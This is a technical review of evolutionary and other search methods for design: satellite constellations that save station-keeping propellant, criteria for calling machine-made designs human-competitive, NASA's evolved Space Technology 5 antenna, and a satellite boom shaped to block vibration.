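The percentages are less remarkable than they sound. By Walker's figures, a 24-hour satellite is at least 5 degrees above the horizon anywhere within 76.3 degrees of the point beneath it, so three evenly spaced geostationary satellites would keep about 95% of the globe in continuous view. The remaining 5%, mostly around the poles, would never have coverage, whereas with the new constellations the worst-served place on Earth has a satellite in view for more than 22 hours a day.

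The loss of coverage compared with Draim's design is also smaller than it looks. Outside the gaps, the 48-hour constellation always has a satellite at least 5 degrees above the horizon. In Draim's 48-hour constellation, the highest satellite can be as low as 2.1 degrees, so his design would also have gaps if users needed 5 degrees.

### How much propellant they save

The clearest gain is in delta-V. The table below gives Singh and colleagues' figures for 6,000 days, with the propellant a 1,000 kg satellite would need using chemical or electric thrusters. Each row shows the satellite in its constellation that needs the most delta-V.

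| Constellation | Delta-V (m/s) | Chemical propellant (kg) | Electric propellant (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geostationary | 833 | 308.8 | 55.1 |
| Draim, 27-hour | 1,689 | 527.1 | 108.5 |
| Draim, 48-hour | 2,010 | 589.8 | 127.7 |
| New, 24-hour | 309 | 128.0 | 20.8 |
| New, 48-hour | 260 | 108.9 | 17.5 |

The geostationary figure is close to the rough estimate of a little under 800 m/s, which suggests that the simulator models the main effect correctly. Chemical propellant would have to make up more than half the initial mass of Draim's satellites.

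The rocket equation converts delta-V to propellant. A satellite that starts with mass M, propellant included, uses

m = M × (1 − e^(−ΔV / (g × I)))

Here g is 9.81 m/s², and I is the specific impulse, a measure of how efficiently a thruster uses propellant. For the chemical thrusters it is 230 seconds, so g × I is about 2,256 m/s. For the geostationary satellite, 833 / 2,256 is 0.369 and e^(−0.369) is 0.691, so propellant makes up 30.9% of the 1,000 kg. For the new 24-hour constellation, 309 / 2,256 is 0.137 and e^(−0.137) is 0.872, so the share is 12.8%.

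The new design therefore saves 181 kg per satellite, which could go to another instrument. Or a satellite that carried the geostationary satellite's full load of propellant could hold its orbit about 2.7 times as long, if its other parts lasted. With electric thrusters, assumed to have a specific impulse of 1,500 seconds, the percentage saving is slightly larger but amounts to only 34 kg, so the search matters much less to an operator who would use them anyway.

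### A map of cheap and expensive orbits

Singh and colleagues also drew two maps that help to explain the result, one for 24-hour orbits and one for 48-hour orbits. For each combination of inclination and node, the maps show the delta-V needed per year, averaged over ten years, to hold a satellite's inclination steady. The delta-V varies mainly because the Sun and Moon change the inclination faster in some orbits than in others.

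The paper puts the inclination of Draim's orbits at 31.3 degrees. At that inclination, the cost depends heavily on the node, and some nodes are very expensive. Draim's design needs four nodes spread all the way around the equator, so its satellites can't all avoid the expensive ones. The satellites of the new constellations all lie in low-cost regions, at inclinations where the cost hardly changes with the node.

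Satellites at those inclinations also drift little relative to one another, so the constellation keeps its coverage even though nothing holds the nodes in place. The team tested this by rotating all four nodes together, while holding the inclinations to within 0.1 degrees instead of 2.5. Over 6,000 days, the delta-V of the satellite that needed the most had a standard deviation of only 35 m/s for the 24-hour design and 23 m/s for the 48-hour one.

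The map shows how much correction each orbit needs. In the regions where orbits need less, the perturbing forces disturb the inclination less. The satellites still need 260 to 309 m/s of correction, so the Sun and Moon don't replace the thrusters. The paper describes the satellites as harnessing the energy of the perturbing forces, which is a stronger claim than the map supports.

The physics behind the map was already known. Graf and Wang reported in 1980 that holding the plane of an inclined 24-hour orbit could take up to four times as much delta-V as holding that of an equatorial one, depending on how the orbit was oriented. Kechichian, in *Orbit Plane Control Strategies for Inclined Geosynchronous Satellite Constellation*, considered five satellites whose inclinations could vary within a tolerance, and discussed choosing the starting nodes to save fuel. So an engineer could have drawn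 such a map before the search and predicted that the designs needing the least delta-V would lie in its low delta-V regions. But the map contains no information about coverage, so the team needed the search to find which four of those orbits, with which shapes and timings, would together keep nearly the whole Earth in view.

### What the designs give up

Some missions can't accept any gaps. For others, the operator can put the gaps at almost any longitude, such as over open ocean, and they stay there because the satellites retrace the same paths over the ground. The operator can also move the gaps east or west more than once, using very little propellant, by slightly changing the satellites' positions along their orbits. Draim's patent also claims versions with gaps over unimportant areas. Singh and colleagues suggest filling the remaining gaps with instruments on geostationary satellites.

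The satellites also move across the sky, whereas a geostationary satellite stays above one point on Earth. For some missions, that fixed position may matter more than saving propellant. Reed told NCSA that the signal delay of about half a second rules out high-speed internet service.

The team did not produce a full plan for operating either constellation. In the paper, they say that a specific mission would probably need minor changes to the orbits, and that managing the manoeuvres better might save more propellant. The search also found many other designs. Singh and colleagues concede that setting up the problem differently could lead to comparable or even slightly better designs, and they do not claim in their award entry to have solved the general problem.

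## What it takes to show that a search has beaten human designers

The four-satellite constellations found by Singh's team need much less propellant than Draim's but cover slightly less of the Earth. Whether they "outperform" his design depends on what the word means. People use it to make at least four different claims about evolved designs, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four meanings of "outperforms"

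The easiest claim to support is that a design scores better than a standard pattern. An engineer has to score both with the same simulator, on the same task and with the same number of satellites. The standard pattern also has to suit the task, or it is too easy to beat.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEO-NA Walker Constellation Design with Bi-objective Optimisation Approaches*, used NSGA-2 to design a low-Earth-orbit constellation that would improve satellite navigation in and around China. Their 182-satellite design gave users an average of 8.15 satellites in view, 42.5% more than a polar constellation with the same number of satellites at the same altitude. But the test region lay between 3 and 54 degrees north, and satellites in polar orbits spend much of their time outside those latitudes. An engineer could have chosen a lower inclination without a search, so much of the gain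 probably comes from the choice of baseline.

A stronger claim is that the design beats the best that specialists can produce with the same variables, simulator and objectives, and a reasonable amount of time. A Walker constellation is the best that people can do under a rule that forbids uneven spacing. If the search can space satellites unevenly and the people can't, the comparison measures how much the rule limits performance.

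A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Optimizing coverage and revisit time in sparse military satellite constellations* (2012), compares a genetic algorithm's designs with traditional ones, including Discoverer II, a proposed space radar with 24 satellites in eight planes. Discoverer II is a better baseline than a textbook pattern because engineers designed it for a particular mission. But it is a Walker constellation, so beating it would not show that the search was better than specialists who were free to space the satellites unevenly. The antenna that a contractor designed for NASA, described in the next section, is closer to the baseline needed to show that a search has beaten human designers.

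Someone might also claim that evolutionary search found a better design than any other method could. That requires a proof that no better design exists. Without one, a comparison can still show which of the tested methods does best on a given problem, if each gets the same computing time, equally careful tuning and repeated runs.

Finally, a design might outperform others in service. Showing this requires satellites in orbit, and records of how well they served their users and how much they cost to launch, maintain and replace.

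### The Humies criteria

The American computer scientist John Koza developed genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. He and his colleagues drew up eight criteria for calling a machine-made result "human-competitive", and the annual Humies awards, which began in 2004, grew out of this work. A result has to meet only one of the criteria. In shortened form, they are:

- A: it matches or improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today
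- B: it equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new when it appeared
- C: it equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts
- D: it is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it was produced
- E: it equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better over time
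- F: it equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement in its field when someone first discovered it
- G: it solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field
- H: it wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

Criteria B, C, E, F and H compare performance. Criterion D concerns novelty and G concerns difficulty, so a result could meet either without beating anything. Criterion A may or may not involve performance, because an improvement on a patent is a gain in performance, while a new patent mainly requires an idea that is new, useful and not obvious.

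The criteria also differ in how strong a comparison they require. Under B and F, the human result can be decades old, while under E it must be the latest one. Only H requires the search and its human competitors to do the same task under the same rules. None of the eight requires a comparison with other search methods or a record of the design in use.

### The 2020 entry

Singh and colleagues claimed every criterion except C and H. They based D on their paper's publication in *Nature Communications* and G on more than half a century of work on the problem. Neither is a measure of how well the constellations perform. The other four claims rest on comparisons with Draim and Walker.

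The entry cites Draim's patent under criterion A, his journal paper under B and his standing as the latest human solver under E. It describes the new constellations as cheap to maintain, with "nearly the same quality of coverage". Neither design Pareto-dominates the other, so the new constellations are "equal to or better than" Draim's only if the propellant saving is worth the gaps in coverage. Many operators would probably think it is, since nobody built Draim's constellation.

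Claim E is the most doubtful. The entry defines the long-standing problem as continuous global coverage with the fewest satellites, but the new constellations solve a more practical problem and don't provide continuous global coverage.

Under F, the entry says the new designs improve on Walker's because they use four satellites instead of five. But Walker's five leave no gaps in coverage. If gaps are acceptable, a design with three geostationary satellites needs even fewer, and the entry acknowledges that most mission planners use three to approximate global coverage.

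The case for A is better. Singh's team ran Draim's patented orbits through the same simulation as their own and found a large difference in a cost that had kept his design from being used. This is good evidence that the search improved on a respected human design. It doesn't show that the search would beat a specialist with equal freedom, because Draim wanted coverage without gaps and worked from a geometric proof. A fairer comparison would be with a specialist today who had the team's simulator, a map of the low-cost orbits and permission to leave gaps.

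### How much credit belongs to the search

The question, the simulator, the search method and the computing power all changed between Draim's work and the new designs. Singh and colleagues believed their study was among the largest experiments of its kind ever attempted.

To credit the evolutionary algorithm in particular, someone would have to run another method with the same simulator and the same five million evaluations. The entry reports no such test. Blind sampling would probably have done badly, because the team had up to 20 numbers to choose. Allowing just three values for each gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion constellations, roughly 700 times as many as the team evaluated. So guiding the search probably mattered, but a different guided search might have done as well.

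### Contests between search methods

Smith's thesis directly compares a local search with a genetic algorithm. Ellipso, a company planning a communications constellation, wanted elliptical orbits that would repeat their path over the ground every 113 revolutions, or 14 days. The orbits also had to turn in step with the Sun and keep their highest points over the northern hemisphere. Smith looked for the size, shape and inclination that would best preserve these three properties for five years.

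The local search was Powell's method, which improves a design along one direction at a time and doesn't need the slope of the score. It was quick and usually reached the right answer. Smith's plot of the score against shape and inclination shows why it sometimes failed. The plot has at least two minima besides the global one, and a local search could settle in either. The genetic algorithm took longer but avoided these other minima.

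| | Powell's method | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the length of the ellipse (km) | 10,496.8968 | 10,496.8969 |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circle) | 0.32986 | 0.32985 |
| Inclination (degrees) | 116.5782 | 116.5782 |

The two orbits are practically identical, so the genetic algorithm's advantage was reliability. Restarting Powell's method from several random points might have removed that advantage. If more than half of all random starts succeed, the chance that five all fail is less than 1 in 32. But on a second problem, in which satellites in elliptical and circular orbits had to mesh like the teeth of gears, Powell's method often went wrong, and Smith stopped using it.

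For sparse coverage, Crossley and Williams found that simulated annealing seemed to need less computation than a genetic algorithm. For navigation constellations, however, *Satellite Navigation Constellation Optimisation Problem Definition for the Application of Genetic Algorithms* (Piñeiro Ramos, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a genetic algorithm did better than simulated annealing. It also reports that particle swarms generally reach better scores than genetic algorithms, and do so faster. In a particle swarm, the candidates move through the range of possible designs, each drawn towards the best designs that it and the others have found.

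Sanders (2025), in *Constellation Optimization Using a Novel Coverage Analysis Method*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared six algorithms. Five of them designed constellations of four satellites, choosing all six orbital numbers for each one, or 24 in total. They tried to minimise the cost

C = t + 2,000,000 × (1 − f)

where t is the maximum revisit time in seconds and f is the fraction of the Earth that the satellites observe at all. Sanders ran the contest for instruments with a fixed viewing angle, and again for instruments that always observe a strip 400 km wide.

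| Algorithm | Cost, fixed angle | Computing time, fixed angle (hours) | Cost, fixed strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 512,811 | 2.4 | 272,679 |
| Simulated annealing | 513,494 | 11.1 | 281,268 |
| Particle swarm | 470,316 | 4.1 | 295,669 |
| Differential evolution | 615,166 | 3.9 | 286,774 |
| CMA-ES | 386,895 | 4.0 | 280,746 |

CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that draws new designs from a cloud around the best recent ones and stretches the cloud in directions that have worked. It clearly won the first contest, where its four satellites observed 90.5% of the Earth and the genetic algorithm's observed 84.2%. The genetic algorithm was fastest, mainly because it changed only a little over half of its population in each generation and had to evaluate only those designs. When Sanders let it run for about as long as CMA-ES, its cost fell to 440,924, which was still worse than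 that of CMA-ES. The genetic algorithm won the contest with the fixed strip.

Most of this ranking is fragile. Sanders gives one result for each setting, while Eiben and Schoenauer recommend more than 15 runs. The settings alone could also change the order. The genetic algorithm reached a cost of 501,234 with 25 designs over 40 generations, but 614,883 with 40 designs over 25 generations. That difference is larger than the genetic algorithm's gap to any rival except CMA-ES. CMA-ES's first place has better support, since three of the four settings Sanders tried gave costs below 405,000.

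The sixth algorithm, NSGA-2, treated the number of satellites as a second objective. Its best four-satellite design covered about as much of the Earth as the genetic algorithm's, and the same run produced designs with other numbers of satellites. Sanders concludes that the best algorithm depends on the use.

The thesis also includes a problem with a known answer. The European Space Agency's two Sentinel-2 satellites fly on opposite sides of one orbit, 180 degrees apart. When Sanders fixed the orbit and let CMA-ES choose the positions, it placed the satellites about 177 degrees apart. The three-degree difference probably reflects where the search stopped rather than an advantage of uneven spacing.

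### Designs that come with a proof

None of these contests can show that a design is the best possible. Williams Rogers, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Satellite Constellation Configuration Design*, provide proofs by turning the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. To minimise the longest gap at one site with N satellites, the designer takes these steps:

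1. List the allowed orbital slots. Each slot j has a variable xⱼ, which is 1 if a satellite occupies it and 0 if not. The variables must add up to N.
2. Divide the mission into time steps, and calculate in advance whether a satellite in each slot would be visible from the site at each step.
3. For each step, add up the occupied slots that are visible. The site has coverage if the total is at least 1.
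4. Count the steps since the site last had coverage. The count returns to 0 whenever coverage resumes.
5. Choose the slots that make the highest count, Z, as small as possible.

If coverage over six steps is yes, no, no, no, yes, no, the counts are 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, and Z is 3.

A standard solver then uses branch and bound, which fixes some slots as occupied or empty and lets the other variables take fractional values, as if part of a satellite could occupy a slot. This easier problem gives a value of Z that no real constellation with those fixed slots can beat. If that value is no better than the best real constellation found so far, the solver discards all the constellations in that branch. When no branch remains that could contain a better design, the best one found is certified as optimal.

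In one example, Williams Rogers and colleagues placed five satellites to serve Seattle. All the slots were in circular orbits about 5,170 km up, with the same inclination. The program covered one day in two-minute steps. The solver took about two and a half minutes to prove that the shortest possible maximum revisit time was 22 minutes. They then optimised the same constellation for two other measures.

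| What the solver optimised | Time with coverage | Longest gap (minutes) | Average gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with coverage | 80.86% | 52 | 18.26 |
| Longest gap | 78.07% | 22 | 14.95 |
| Average gap | 80.02% | 44 | 12.43 |

The proofs here show that no single design is best on all three measures. An evolutionary search might also return a different design for each measure, but it could have missed one that was best on all three.

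They do so only for the chosen slots and time steps. A gap of 11 steps means the site had no coverage at 11 successive moments two minutes apart, so the real gap lasts between 20 and 24 minutes, unless a satellite makes a very short pass between two of those moments. The Seattle proof also doesn't cover elliptical orbits or other inclinations.

In another example from the paper, the choice of slots changed how many satellites were needed. The constellation had to observe the International Space Station and three ground stations. The solver proved that 43 satellites were the fewest possible with one family of slots, but the number fell to 41 when the researchers added a second family.

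Williams Rogers and colleagues discuss genetic algorithms in their review of earlier work but did not test one against their own method. Such a test would be useful because a genetic algorithm restricted to the Seattle slots could at best match 22 minutes, so any gap would show how far its design was from the best possible one.

The four-satellite constellations would be harder to certify. Ten values for each of five orbital parameters give 100,000 possible slots. With two-minute steps over 48 hours and ground points one degree apart, a table showing which points are visible from each slot at each step would have more than nine trillion entries, even without accounting for eight years of drift. A coarser grid would shrink the table, but the proof would cover fewer designs.

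### What operators have adopted

Evolutionary search has informed real mission planning. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *How Algorithmic Darwinism Is Propelling Space Evolution*, nearly two decades of such work "shaped a key government satellite architecture", and the team behind it advises a national satellite programme, which the article does not name. The stated goal is to give officials a full set of trade-offs, not one finished design, so the search could have influenced a decision without any evolved constellation being launched. Purdue News reported only that the Purdue design was under consideration. Neither account identifies an evolved constellation in orbit, though a defence programme could have flown one without disclosing it.

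The constellations that large operators are known to fly are mostly regular. Piñeiro Ramos and colleagues write that Walker's framework can describe most constellations, including Europe's Galileo navigation satellites and the Iridium communications network. Zhang and colleagues report that China's BeiDou-3 navigation system has 24 satellites in a Walker pattern of three planes, plus six in higher orbits. All three systems need continuous coverage, which suits symmetrical patterns, so they provide little evidence about whether uneven spacing is better for a few satellites in low orbits.

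Regular patterns also have practical advantages that a coverage score leaves out. One rocket can release several satellites into the same plane, but moving them to different planes takes a lot of propellant. At 600 km, a satellite travels at about 7.6 km/s, so turning its path by one degree requires a velocity change of about 130 m/s. That is half the 16-year total for the satellite in the new 48-hour constellation that needs the most. A spare can also replace any satellite in its own plane with only a small manoeuvre. Both advantages come from putting several satellites in each plane. An irregular constellation can do this too, but a search that scores only coverage does not favour designs that do.

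Williams Rogers and colleagues designed constellations to keep Morgantown in West Virginia and Seoul in continuous view, and found that the design with the fewest satellites took more delta-V to deploy than a larger one. It had 18 satellites and needed a total of 98.05 km/s. When they minimised delta-V instead, the best design had 20 satellites and needed 89.75 km/s. They assumed simple manoeuvres, so a better deployment plan might change both figures.

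Failures are easier to plan for in a symmetrical constellation, because losing any satellite leaves the same pattern of gaps, shifted in place and time. An unevenly spaced constellation can also lose more coverage when a satellite fails. In the earlier three-satellite illustration, the longest gap between the equator and latitude 31 was 8 hours with even spacing and 5 hours 20 minutes with planes 80, 80 and 200 degrees apart.

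If one satellite fails, the longest gap between passes in the even constellation is still 8 hours. Its passes near latitude 31 had come in pairs, at 0:00, 8:00 and 16:00, and at least one pass remains at each of those times, while the gap at the equator grows from 4 hours to 8. If the uneven constellation loses its first satellite, the remaining passes near latitude 31 are at 5:20, 10:40, 13:20 and 18:40, which leaves a gap of 10 hours 40 minutes before the 5:20 pass the next day. Losing either of the other two satellites also leaves a gap of that length somewhere in the band. The uneven constellation is therefore better only while all three satellites work.

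A search can allow for satellite failures if its designers include them in the score. Williams Rogers and colleagues report that in 1998 Lansard, Frayssinhes and Palmade, of the French company Alcatel, used genetic algorithms to make a constellation cheaper and more robust to satellite failure while keeping continuous global coverage. Lansard's team restricted the search to two layers of Walker patterns. Exact methods can also include failures. In another of their examples, Williams Rogers and colleagues required both Morgantown and Brisbane to have at least two satellites in view at every time step, so that losing any one would still leave coverage. The solution required 13 satellites.

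## Irregular antennas and trusses

NASA has flown an evolved antenna, though no operator has announced an evolved constellation in orbit. Engineers have also built irregular structures that a genetic algorithm designed to block vibration. They measured both the antenna and the structures in laboratories, so the evidence does not come from simulations alone.

The designs are unconventional in that they lack the regularity that makes a design easy to calculate. When all the sections of a truss are identical, an engineer can analyse one and reuse the result for the others. Similarly, engineers often arrange the springs under a machine so that its sliding and tilting motions do not affect each other, which simplifies the analysis (Ponslet and Eldred, 1996, *Discrete Optimization of Isolator Locations for Vibration Isolation Systems*). A regular design may therefore be standard because engineers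 could calculate it rather than because it performs best.

An unconventional design can still have an explanation. Orbital planes spaced 80, 80 and 200 degrees apart are unusual, but a short calculation of pass times shows why they leave shorter gaps between passes.

### What the Space Technology 5 mission needed

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three small satellites, each about 53 cm across and weighing about 25 kg with fuel. They were to test new technology and measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite had one antenna on top and one underneath. The original plan put the satellites in a highly elliptical orbit reaching about 35,000 km, from which they would communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground.

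*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the main requirements for the antenna.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmitting frequency | 8,470 MHz |
| Receiving frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
| Gain, 40 to 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, all the way round | at least 0 dB |
| Standing wave ratio, transmitting | below 1.2 |
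| Standing wave ratio, receiving | below 1.5 |
| Height and diameter | below 15.24 cm each |
| Mass | below 165 g |

An antenna's gain in a given direction is the ratio of the power it sends that way to the power an ideal antenna would send that way if it spread the same total power equally in all directions. Engineers state gain in decibels, which are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of this ratio. A gain of 0 dB means equal power, 2 dB means about 1.6 times as much, and −5 dB means about a third. The mission counted only circularly polarised waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel.

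The standing wave ratio measures how well the antenna matches its cable. When the match is poor, some of the power reflects back along the cable, which makes the voltage vary along its length. The ratio S is the highest voltage divided by the lowest, and the reflected share of the power is ((S − 1)/(S + 1))². At a ratio of 1.2, 0.8% of the power reflects, and at 1.5, 4% does.

A contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix antenna, which has four wires wound around a common axis. Lohn's team worked on the same problem independently and at the same time.

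The two groups had slightly different targets, however. The mission managers also had a "desired" pattern, with gain rising to 2 dB at 80 degrees from the axis and 4 dB at 90 degrees, and would accept an antenna that came closer to this pattern than to the strict requirement. They accepted the helix although it did not strictly meet the requirement.

### Two encodings and two scores

Lohn's team decided in advance that the antenna would have four identical wire arms, each a quarter turn from the next, so the search had to design only one arm. The program copied it three times. The team used two genetic algorithms with different encodings.

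The first encoding stored an arm as a tree of construction commands. One command adds a straight wire of a given length and radius, and three others rotate the building direction around the x, y or z axis. Construction begins at the top of a 0.4 cm wire that points straight up. The commands "add 1 cm, turn 90 degrees around the x axis, add 2 cm" would produce a wire that rises and then runs level. Where the tree branches, each branch continues from the point reached so far, so the wire can fork.

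The finished shape is hard to predict from the commands. The best program contained runs of up to a dozen turns, although two turns are enough to point the next piece of wire in any direction.

The second encoding listed the three coordinates of the end of each piece of wire as real numbers. An arm with four pieces needed 12 numbers and could not fork.

The two searches also had different fitness functions. For the tree encoding, the score was a product of three terms, and lower was better:

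F = V × G × N

- V multiplies the standing wave ratios at the two frequencies, after an adjustment. Any excess above 1.15 when transmitting, or above 1.25 when receiving, counts three times. Ratios below 1.1 count as 1.1, so the search gains nothing by improving them further.
- G is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall in gain below 0.5 dB. The program adds up the shortfalls over about 800 directions, spaced 5 degrees apart.
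- N is 1 plus a tenth of the number of directions in which the gain is below about 0 dB.

Suppose a design has a standing wave ratio of 1.3 when transmitting and 1.2 when receiving. The transmitting ratio becomes 1.3 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.6, so V is 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92. If the gain is −0.5 dB in ten directions and high enough everywhere else, the total shortfall is 10 dB, and G and N are both 2. The score is 1.92 × 2 × 2 = 7.68. The best possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

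The 0.5 dB target was slightly stricter than the requirement, to allow for simulation errors. The score did not reward the higher gains in the managers' desired pattern.

The fitness function for antennas encoded as a list of real numbers set a target gain of 3 dB between 40 and 80 degrees from the axis, and added up the squares of the shortfalls at both frequencies. Squaring gave more weight to larger shortfalls, so a direction with a gain of 1 dB added 4 to the score, while one with −1 dB added 16. The function did not include the standing wave ratio.

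The team also allowed for imperfect manufacture in the tree search. The program scored each design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. A design that depended on exact dimensions therefore scored badly. These antennas also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies. This makes sense because an antenna's behaviour depends on its size relative to the wavelength, so a small change in frequency has a similar effect to a small change in size.

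Each satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made it slow to simulate. During the search, the program therefore modeled the antenna on an infinite metal sheet. Afterwards the team checked the best designs on a sheet with the shape and size of the satellite's top.

### The first antenna against the helix

The team built the best antenna from each search and published measurements for ST5-3-10, the one from the tree encoding. They tested it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. Lohn and colleagues report that it met all the performance requirements, with gains of 2 to 4 dB over a wider range of angles than the helix. However, the measured standing wave ratio was slightly above the limits. The team attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would bring it within the limits.

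The antenna also did not need the phasing circuit that feeds the helix's four wires with the right delays. Its first prototype took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. But its branching wires were slightly difficult to make without automated machinery for bending and soldering.

The team's descriptions of the comparison vary. Lohn, Hornby and Linden state in their Humies entry, *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, that the contractor's antenna failed the mission requirements and theirs met them, but its abstract calls the antennas "comparable in performance". Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) later wrote in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* that both evolved antennas "outperformed" the contractor's.

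The difference probably depends on the target used. ST5-3-10 did better on the written requirement. The contractor had optimised the helix for high gain between 75 and 90 degrees from the axis at the transmitting frequency, which was closer to what the managers wanted. The result is good evidence that the search could match specialists on a real task, but weaker evidence that it could beat them. The team did not compare its genetic algorithms with other search methods.

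### A new orbit and a new antenna

While ST5-3-10 was being tested for flight, a change of launch arrangements moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The satellites now also needed a gain of at least −5 dB within 40 degrees of the antenna's axis. This ruled out ST5-3-10, because an antenna with four identical arms sends nothing straight along its axis.

The antenna's symmetry prevents it from radiating straight up. A wire does not radiate in the direction it points, so only the horizontal components of the current can radiate straight up. Each horizontal component in one arm has an equal and opposite one in the arm across from it, and their waves cancel.

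Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how the team changed the search. The new antenna had a single arm, which removed the symmetry. The team no longer let the wire fork, because branching antennas had been hard to build precisely enough. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the gain also had to stay nearly constant around the axis. The team therefore replaced N in the score with a smoothness term based on the standard deviation of the gain around the axis at each angle.

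They also gave each angle its own target gain, lower limit and weight.

| Angle from the axis (degrees) | Target (dB) | Lower limit (dB) | Weight, lower frequency | Weight, higher frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 35 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 40 to 80 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 to 4 |
| 85 to 90 | −3 | −5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

A gain at or above the target added no penalty points. Each decibel missing between the target and the lower limit added one point, and each decibel below the limit added three. At 60 degrees, a gain of 1 dB therefore added one point, while −1 dB added 2 + 3 = 5. The program then multiplied these points by the weight. The new requirement near the axis was only −5 dB, but the score used a target of 2 dB there with a low weight, so the search could give up gain near the axis to increase it at more important angles.

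Changing the software and evolving the new design took less than a month, compared with about three months for the original work. According to the NASA summary *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team designed, built and tested two new antennas in that time, and NASA approved one of them, ST5-33-142-7, for flight. It passed its tests at Goddard. The three satellites launched on 22 March 2006, and Linden and colleagues report that they operated successfully throughout the mission. The team describes the antenna as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

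They also compared pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite, since each satellite carried two. Two helices achieved 38% efficiency, one helix with one evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The paper does not define efficiency or mention any redesign of the helix for the lower orbit. If the contractor never had the chance to adapt the helix, part of the difference comes from comparing an antenna designed for the new orbit with one designed for the old.

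The 93% figure also may not describe the satellites that flew. Linden and colleagues call the evolved antenna one of the mission's antennas, and according to a bibliographer's note on the 2011 paper, NASA flew both types. If each satellite carried one of each, 80% is the relevant figure.

The speed of the redesign seems to be the strongest result. The engineers had to notice that symmetry was the obstacle and choose new weights, but they did not have to work out a new shape by hand.

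Lohn and colleagues call ST5-3-10 "organic-looking" and say that expert designers would probably not have produced it, but neither they nor Linden and colleagues explain what each bend does. The antenna's behaviour still follows from ordinary electromagnetic theory, which the simulator applies. The team gives no figure for how far a joint can move before the antenna fails its requirements. Their difficulty with forked wires shows that precision mattered, and they included random errors in the first search to limit that problem.

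Evolved antennas can have regular shapes. For TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite, the same group restricted the search to a standard form, a row of crossed rods along an axis, and varied only the height of the row and the sizes and spacing of the rods. They ran the search about 150 times, then improved the results in two more stages, the second of which refined the best 23 designs. One design exceeded the specification and could replace two kinds of antenna that the mission had planned to use. The Space Technology 5 antenna was irregular because its encoding allowed the wire to bend freely.

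### A boom with displaced joints

Engineers usually control vibration in aerospace structures by adding heavy damping material, which turns the vibration into heat. In *Passive vibration control via unusual geometries*, Keane (1995) instead changed the shape of the load-bearing structure so that less vibration would travel along it, a potentially much cheaper method.

Keane started with a tower that two astronauts from the space shuttle Atlantis assembled in November 1985, according to the University of Southampton's *Vibrations in Space*. A sensitive instrument might sit at one end of such a structure and vibrating machinery at the other. He first studied a flat version made of 40 beams. The genetic algorithm moved the joints and scored each design by the vibration energy that reached the far end, averaged over a 100 Hz-wide frequency band. It evaluated 4,500 designs in 18 generations, which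 took a group of workstations two weeks.

*The design of a satellite boom with enhanced vibration performance* (1996) describes how Keane then extended the method to three dimensions. The boom his group eventually built was 4.5 m long. Its regular version had ten identical sections, called bays, each with an equilateral triangle as its cross-section. The search could move a joint by up to 9 cm (20% of the length of a bay) in each of the three directions. Ten bays have 11 triangles of joints. If the two end triangles stayed fixed, the search had 27 joints to move and therefore 81 coordinates to set.

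### How a change of shape can block vibration

Vibration travels along a beam as a wave. When the wave reaches a joint, part of it continues and part reflects. The vibration that gets through the whole boom depends on how these reflections combine.

In the regular boom, the joints are 45 cm apart. A reflection from the next joint has to travel an extra 90 cm, there and back. If the wavelength is 90 cm, the two reflections line up and add together. The same happens at every joint after that, so most of the wave turns back. If the wavelength is 180 cm, the second reflection is half a wavelength behind the first and cancels it, so most of the wave continues. A regular boom therefore blocks some frequencies well and lets others through almost freely. (A real truss is more complicated, since its beams also cross at angles and carry bending, stretching and twisting waves, which travel at different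 speeds.)

Moving the joints changes the distances, so reflections that used to cancel can add instead. If the distances differ from bay to bay, the boom can block many frequencies in the chosen band. Forrester and Keane, in *Multi-variable Geometry Repair and Optimization of Passive Vibration Isolators*, report the earlier finding that each irregular bay filters a certain range of frequencies and that the effects of the bays accumulate.

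Reductions in vibration accumulate quickly from bay to bay. If every bay let through half the energy, ten bays would let through (1/2)¹⁰, or about a thousandth, which is a reduction of 30 dB. Real bays do not all contribute equally, and waves also bounce back and forth between them.

This works without damping. The vibration energy stays near the end where it entered or returns to its source, so equipment at that end may not benefit.

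The theory explains why an irregular truss like the boom blocks vibration, and a computer can calculate how much a particular truss blocks. But the theory gives no short reason why one joint should move 4 cm to the left and another 6 cm to the right.

### Predicted and measured isolation

For the flat truss, Keane predicted an average isolation of about 60 dB, so only a millionth of the energy would get through. Keane and Bright (1996) built and tested the designs and measured about 50 dB. That is a very large reduction, but ten times as much energy got through as predicted. The detailed response also differed somewhat from the theory.

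The three-dimensional boom reduced vibration less but matched its prediction better. Moshrefi-Torbati, Keane and colleagues predicted an average reduction of 30 dB over a 100 Hz band and achieved it in the laboratory (*Passive vibration control of a satellite boom structure by geometric optimisation*, 2003). Any errors in building the boom evidently did not ruin the average.

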